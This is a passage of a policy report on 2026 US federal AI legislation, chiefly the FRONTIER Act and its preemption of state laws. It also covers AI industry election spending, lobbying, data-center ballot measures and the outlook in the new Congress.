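The Washington Examiner reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labor groups. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission complained that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Bullock also opposed the draft as written, but found the commission's criticism misguided because no other bill had proposed a stronger framework. The sponsors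 narrowed the preemption clause in response to seven weeks of feedback, according to a copy of Trahan's announcement kept by Capitol Releases.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require of developers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. The bill drops the sections on schools and the workforce and concentrates on catastrophic risk, which it defines much as California does.

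The bill has three tiers, and a company in a higher tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, covering its intended uses and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. They must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.
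- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, register with the Commerce Department, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the framework. They must also regularly send the department a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
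- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. They must retain a licensed independent verification organization, which assesses their safety measures at least every six months.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte: *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But under the revenue tests, a well-funded laboratory that had sold almost nothing would escape both upper tiers no matter how much it spent on training.

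An auditor checks each year whether a company follows its safety framework. A licensed verification organization judges whether the framework itself is good enough, which the Illinois audits do not do. The Commerce Department would also have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

The licensed assessors would apply a cost-benefit standard. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected loss would be

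0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so on a simple comparison of expected values it would pass. It might pass even if the developer could cheaply remove most of the danger. Assessors could ask for more, since the bill does not require this exact calculation, but a more demanding standard would compare the cost of each additional safeguard with the harm it prevents.

Bullock had also criticized the June draft because it set no clear consequences for a developer that ignores its assessor's advice. The FRONTIER Act fixes this mainly for emergencies. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. For lesser problems, as in the June draft, the developer must report to the government how it plans to respond and include the assessor's opinion on whether that response is adequate. A developer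 that refuses to grant access or file its reports faces penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty specifically for inadequate safeguards. The Commerce Department could write rules requiring corrective action, and the bill's effect would depend heavily on them.

Developers would choose and presumably pay their assessors, so assessors would still have an incentive to be lenient. The department could revoke an assessor's license if models the assessor had approved turned out to be too dangerous. But licensed assessors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This immunity might persuade more organizations to become assessors, but it would remove one of the ordinary penalties for doing the work badly.

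State attorneys general could sue developers for violations and collect the same penalties, which is a larger role than most preemption proposals give them. But the US attorney general could take over in practice. If the Justice Department sued first, states could not sue over the same violations while the federal case was pending. If it sued later, any state cases already under way would pause. A weak federal settlement could then end a stronger state case.

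### Emergency orders against a dangerous model

The June draft had no section on emergency orders. The FRONTIER Act was introduced six weeks after the Fable 5 order, and its Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover training and internal use as well as public release.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. If the secretary ordered a model off the market on day 0, the developer would have until day 10 to request a hearing. The secretary would then have up to 30 days to decide, so a decision might not come until day 40. The provisional order would lapse by day 45.

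To keep the model off the market longer, the secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding before the provisional one lapsed. A final order lasts 90 days, so the two together could suspend the model for up to

45 + 90 = 135 days.

The secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but would have to make a new finding for each renewal. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it if the danger passed. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could face up to ten years in prison.

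A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose six weeks of sales before it had an ordinary right to judicial review. Six weeks is a long time in the AI industry, but a court case over a truly dangerous model could easily take too long to prevent harm.

The word "imminent" may limit the secretary's power less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A government lawyer could argue that any released model capable of helping terrorists build a biological weapon presents such a risk now, even if no one is trying to use it that way. A court might require more, but it's not clear that the definition does.

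Section 8 would also be the government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make another order like the one on Fable 5 harder to justify. Officials could still use export controls for a different reason, such as ordinary espionage, and a developer that suspected a pretext could sue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might also choose not to use the new power, because he is skeptical about AI safety.

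### Which state rules the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 drops the phrase "specifically regulating" and bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Those are also the subjects of the bill's federal rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Four savings clauses preserve state authority over:

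- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- the use of AI by deployers and users, as long as the state does not regulate how developers train, test or release models;
- the protection of minors from harm caused by AI systems;
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

This is close to the one-for-one trade that Bullock had recommended. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had objected to the draft's preemption, now supports the bill, according to a statement from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which advocates for AI safeguards, welcomed some of the changes. But its president, Brad Carson, still objected that preemption would begin immediately while the federal assessment system would take years to set up.

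The dates in the bill support part of that objection. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, state rules in the three areas would become unenforceable at once. The Commerce Department would have until late August to set up an incident reporting system, and large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their federal safety frameworks and get their first compliance audits. California could not enforce its framework requirement in the meantime, and Illinois would lose the audits due to begin in January 2028. The licensed assessments would take longer, but no state requires an equivalent, so their delay alone would not remove an existing protection. Congress could close most of the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement took effect.

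Carson also warned that courts might apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The wording of the section on incident reporting supports his concern. Its heading refers to frontier AI, but the text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not clearly limited to catastrophes. If a state required the developer of a diagnostic model to report injuries to patients, the developer could argue that Section 9 blocks the requirement.

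The word "new" is also unclear. It could mean obligations that states adopt after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 might survive. It could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal law, in which case a state could enforce an exact copy of the federal rules. The sponsors' summary suggests the bill would displace the three existing safety laws, but a judge would start with the statute's text, which the sponsors could easily clarify.

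The most serious problem may be that Section 9 applies to all AI developers, while the federal duties apply only to those above the computing threshold, which the Commerce Department could raise but not lower. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither the federal safety duties nor Section 8 would cover it, and states could not impose their own transparency or audit rules. This may already be a practical concern, since Mythos did not appear on CSIS's May list of models above the threshold.

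Carson also criticized the lack of an expiration date. The July bill would preempt less state law than the June draft, but permanently instead of for three years. For rules on how employers and hospitals use AI, the July bill is clearly better. For frontier safety, permanent preemption is risky when nobody knows which models will be dangerous in three years, especially because the department can only raise the threshold.

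### Four state laws under each proposal

The table below shows how each proposal would affect four state laws. The 2025 moratorium is the House's ten-year version, and the child-chatbot law is California's SB 243 on companion chatbots. The last column shows the effect if Congress amended only Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, to let states go further than the federal rules.

| State law | 2025 moratorium | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill | FRONTIER Act with a floor |
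|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier safety | Blocked | Blocked | Mostly blocked; *doubtful* because of "new" | *Doubtful*: depends on whether each rule is stricter |
| AB 2013, training data | Blocked | Blocked | Stands | Stands |
| Colorado SB 26-189, automated decisions | Blocked | Employers' duties probably stand; vendors' duties *doubtful* | Stands | Stands |
| SB 243, chatbots and children | Blocked | *Doubtful* | Stands | Stands |

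The July bill would not preempt AB 2013, because that law's disclosures about copyright and personal information have little to do with catastrophic risk. SB 243 is even less likely to be preempted, since the savings clause for minors has no exception for laws that affect how developers train models. A state could therefore require a safer chatbot for children even if the company had to retrain its model to build one.

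SB 53 is the only law in the table whose treatment would change much if Congress turned the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, into a floor. Even without that change, SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers might survive, because it is not clearly a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duty of the kind that Section 9 covers. Preserving state whistleblower protections matters more under the July bill than under the June draft, because the June draft had its own and the July bill has none.

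### Trahan's proposal for a floor

On November 19, after Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause so that states could keep or adopt more protective rules. Illinois could then require an additional audit, and a state could regulate a dangerous model that fell below the federal threshold. In July, Trahan had praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard."

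Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law was more protective. If Congress didn't specify, the courts would decide, probably after a developer sued a state or refused to comply with its law. Reporting deadlines would be easy to compare. The federal bill gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, while California gives them 15 days, so developers would have to meet the stricter federal deadline.

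Coverage is much harder to compare. California's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the federal bill's large tier depends mostly on spending. Consider two companies that have each trained a frontier model:

- Company A earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework in California but not under the federal bill.
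- Company B earns $30 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish one under the federal bill but not in California.

California's law is more protective when applied to Company A, and the federal bill is more protective when applied to Company B, so neither is more protective overall. A court comparing the laws as a whole could therefore strike down a state protection that the federal bill lacks. Comparing individual provisions, as federal health privacy rules do, and applying the state requirement wherever a company can comply with both laws would make more sense.

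Congress could instead let the Commerce Department decide. That would be quicker and might produce more consistent answers, but Trump has already told the same department to list "onerous" state AI laws. A hostile commerce secretary could find that a demanding state audit distracts companies from safety and is therefore less protective. States would be more secure if Congress wrote the comparison into the statute, limited the department to giving advice, and let courts make the final decision.

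A floor would also take away much of what Republicans gained from the bargain, because developers would still have to follow any stricter state rules. Obernolte's office had promoted the FRONTIER Act as a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state laws, and his cosponsors from both parties praised it for similar reasons. Developers might accept a floor if the federal rules were demanding enough that few states wanted to add to them, but Republicans who supported the bill for its uniformity would have less reason to vote for it.

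### Other proposals and the position in Congress

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different proposal, which Senate negotiators were working on in September. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. This could demand more of developers than publishing a safety plan, but its effect would depend on who could enforce it.

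Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that two Democrats offered their own plans on the same day in October. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on catastrophic risks. A House Democrat circulated a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's civil penalties, lawsuits can compensate victims, but they usually come after the damage.

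On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act first, and the developer would have to challenge the order later. Anthropic's approach would protect companies better against orders like the one on Fable 5, but it could delay action in an emergency. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

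By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Some narrower bills had advanced further than the broad frameworks. In January, the Senate passed one that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026).

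The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan could then write the floor into the new bill from the start. In December, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm results could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

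## How public opinion reaches AI law through elections and lobbying

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but very few choose a candidate based on that issue, so members of Congress risk little by doing nothing. A federal bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate and some agreement on preemption. State bills need neither, so the states have acted first. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, with little measurable success.

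### How few voters rank AI first

In May 2026, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which issue Congress should make its top priority. One percent chose AI, and 15 percent chose government corruption. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar result from the Republican polling firm Cygnal after the November election. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "the bottom option at one percent" among the issues that drove people's votes.

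Voters gave other issues priority over AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. In Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. Congressional staffers had expected this. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers in April to name the three issues that would matter most to voters, 93 percent included inflation and 6 percent included AI or data centers.

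CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting from exit polls that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. But voters can call any number of issues a major factor, while they can name only one as the most important. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote in a Pew survey that also let people rate each issue separately. The CBS question was also about data centers rather than AI itself, and people associate data centers with electricity bills and noise as well as AI.

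Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race, and 1 percent of them decide entirely on AI. If those 3,000 voters hold the same views as the public, about two-thirds want more regulation and one-tenth want less. A candidate who promised regulation would gain an advantage of roughly

2,000 − 300 = 1,700 votes,

or about 0.6 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, but most House races aren't close. The calculation leaves out people for whom AI is one consideration among several, so it probably understates the effect somewhat.

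Voters who don't rank AI as their top issue may still approve of a politician who regulates it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. So a member of Congress can expect some credit for supporting AI rules but very little blame for failing to pass any.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In July, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Republicans had a small lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll on which party voters trusted to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), but Democrats went on to win the election.

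### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The $250 million figure in some headlines includes about $170 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry.

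The two main networks disagree about regulation, and each supports candidates from both parties.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
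| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election. The electoral effect of Anthropic's support for Public First is harder to measure because, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) in The Intercept, the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Some of Leading the Future's spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the same investigation, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

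Both networks concentrated on primaries, where turnout is low and a few million dollars can reach a large share of the voters. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) on the single race involving Bores, though Stan's figures for that race add up to slightly more. As of late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge quotes observers who think the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. The networks may also have been copying Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC.

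White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls the strategy of the super PAC Fairshake "back the winners." Fairshake gives modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards friendly politicians and gives the group an impressive record. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC's overall win rate is therefore a poor measure of its power.

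### What happened in the races they targeted

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-authored the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future treated his campaign for Congress as a chance to warn other legislators against promoting AI rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. Bores lost the June primary in New York's 12th District to Micah Lasher.

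The defeat doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. It also doesn't show that Leading the Future's money beat Bores, because Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him. Still, a state legislator who sees $8 million spent against the author of an AI bill might well decide to work on something else. This deterrent effect would be valuable to the industry, and election results can't measure it. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," which may have partly offset the deterrent effect.

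The table below shows some of the other races in which AI groups spent money. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The table also includes two smaller groups: Guardrails Alliance, which supports stronger regulation, and Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group.

| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, R (White gives $4.1 million) | Graham lost |
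| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, R | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins, R | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, R, in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, R | Evans lost |
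| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, R, in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, R, in his primary | Ricketts won |

A bad year for Republicans explains the 2026 results more simply than Public First's claim that they were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Most Republicans whom either side supported in the closest races lost, including Public First's candidate Marques. Collins had helped sponsor the amendment that removed the AI moratorium from the 2025 budget bill, so opponents of preemption lost a Republican ally when she was defeated.

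The campaigns also gave voters little chance to express an opinion on AI. The two big networks' television and digital ads mostly avoided the subject, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). If an ad for Graham was about something else, a vote against her is weak evidence of what voters think about AI policy. South Carolina is a partial exception, because her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline."

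Michigan offers slightly better evidence, since the winner, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, called AI the most important issue of the election. He wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. His victory shows that a candidate can take those positions and win a competitive state in a good year for Democrats, but it doesn't show that the positions helped him. In Colorado, Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, who sponsored the state's 2024 AI Act, which has since been repealed. Rutinel will serve in the U.S. House, which can vote on whether states may pass similar laws.

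### What lobbying figures leave out

Nobody can give a reliable total for spending on federal AI lobbying. Organizations that lobby Congress must report their total lobbying spending every quarter and list the subjects they discussed, but they don't have to say how much they spent on each. If a company spends $1 million on lobbyists who discuss taxes, trade and AI, its report doesn't show whether AI took up a tenth of their time or most of it. Adding up the totals of every company that mentions AI would greatly exaggerate the amount spent on AI.

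Spending by companies that mainly make AI gives a better idea of the scale of AI lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024, but that covered all the issues it lobbied on, from privacy law to advertising rules. OpenAI's 2024 total was less than a quarter of what Leading the Future later spent against Bores.

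Lobbying may still matter more than campaign spending because it affects wording that almost no voter will read, such as the disputed phrase "specifically regulating" in the Great American AI Act. Legislators can learn from a poll that people want children protected from chatbots, but not whether to use that phrase or a narrower one. Companies, unions and advocacy groups usually know which version they want and can help legislators choose.

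Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, suspects that some AI leaders ask for regulation without wanting much of it. He paraphrased their message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really." This is too cynical about companies that have endorsed specific laws, as OpenAI did with the Illinois audit law. But a company lobbying on a popular subject does have the advantage that it can support a bill in public and weaken it in private.

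### Why a popular federal bill can still fail

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. Budget reconciliation avoids this requirement, but its rules exclude most regulation.

A bill must usually get through committee before the full chamber votes on it. The committee's chair decides which bills receive a hearing and a vote, and can stop a popular bill by not scheduling it. Either of the FRONTIER Act's two House committees could slow it. Members also have limited time, and AI, which 1 percent of voters rank as their top issue, competes for that time with inflation and a war.

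Preemption makes these ordinary obstacles worse. Many supporters of strict AI rules oppose overriding state laws, and many supporters of preemption want only light federal rules, so a bill that combines strict rules with preemption can lose votes from both groups. A sponsor can't solve this by dropping preemption, because most Republican and industry supporters accept federal rules only in exchange for it.

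Both parties are divided over federal preemption. Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise have pushed for it, while Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah have resisted at least the broad versions. Democrats are more united against a moratorium on state AI laws, but Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported one, and Representative Lori Trahan agreed to preempt some state rules in exchange for federal ones. Democrats also disagree about how ambitious federal rules should be. El-Sayed's proposed ban on superintelligence goes well beyond anything in the FRONTIER Act. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told Mills's panel that he opposed a national ban on building data centers.

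Voters put little pressure on either party to settle the preemption dispute. A third of adults don't know which level of government should lead on AI, and in Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment, Republican-aligned voters were nearly neutral about politicians who support preemption.

### How the states get around these obstacles

Most state legislatures can pass a bill with a simple majority, and in most states one party controls both chambers and the governorship. All the companion-chatbot laws of early 2026 came from such states. State legislators also don't have to settle the preemption dispute before they act.

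California's SB 243, the first of the major chatbot laws, shows how quickly public concern can produce a statute. In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed a lawsuit over her son's suicide. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 a few months later, and Garcia campaigned for it. More families came forward during 2025, and that August the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI. The legislature passed the bill in September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025.

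Before passing SB 243, legislators removed a requirement for regular outside audits, and Common Sense Media withdrew its support because it thought the bill had become too weak. The group preferred AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other serious dangers. Technology companies lobbied against AB 1064. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might keep minors from using such tools at all.

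Newsom may have been right to veto AB 1064, since a company can't easily guarantee what a chatbot will never say. Families and advocates put the problem on the agenda, and public concern made it hard for him to reject every bill. But negotiations among legislators, companies and the governor, not public concern, settled how strict the law would be. Garcia's state, Florida, still lacks a comparable law.

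Ballot measures let voters bypass the legislature. On November 3, 2026, local governments in ten states held 41 votes related to data centers, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The opponents' only loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Piqua and Urbana, for example, banned all data centers, while Defiance and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts.

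Opposition crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the same panel that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that voted for restrictions. CBS found that most Republicans didn't want a data center in their area, though they mostly still voted for Republican candidates. In March, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had pointed out in *As the US Midterms Approach* that both progressives and Trump supporters were resisting data centers, and suggested that the resistance could grow into a national movement.

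The 40 victories aren't clear evidence of support for AI regulation, because voters had other reasons to oppose data centers. They worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and would have had some of the same objections to a large factory. Persily thought those concerns were rational but that anxiety about AI also affected how people saw the buildings. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works," which suggests they objected to more than the water use.

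Local votes also can't produce most of the rules that people ask for in polls. A town can refuse to rezone land for a data center, but the developer may build it in the next county, and the models trained there will still reach the town. Illinois voters sided against data centers in all seven of the state's measures, but they couldn't have passed a city law on AI audits because SB 315 reserved AI regulation for the state. The United States has no national ballot measures, so people who want a federal rule have to go through Congress.

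### The new Congress and preemption

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping them. CBS found that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. This is weak evidence that the issue changed votes, because large majorities of all voters opposed a local data center, and we should expect a group that large to lean Democratic in a year when Democrats won.

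Some politicians began to respond before the election. Mamo noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as it approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Investors apparently reacted to the results too. Smith reports that technology stocks fell by $2.5 trillion in the following days, though other news may have contributed.

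The new majority will be able to investigate AI companies more easily than it can regulate them, because a committee can issue subpoenas without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, as saying technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas." Hearings could also make AI a more prominent issue, which would make doing nothing politically riskier.

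Committee control will also affect preemption. Maria Cantwell, who led the Democratic opposition to the 2025 moratorium, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. She could decline to schedule a bill that broadly overrides state laws. In the House, Trahan has already proposed a federal floor rather than a broad override.

President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His preference for a light national framework is hard to reconcile with a federal floor that states could exceed. Democrats therefore need some Republican support to pass strict rules. Preemption also needs votes from both parties, since Republicans can't pass it alone.

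Without an agreement, state laws stay in force and states can keep adding to them. Delay therefore hurts companies that want preemption more than Democrats who want to protect state laws. AI companies may offer more in exchange for a single national standard once the New York and Illinois safety laws take effect, or they may find that complying with the state laws is cheaper than they feared and stop asking for one.
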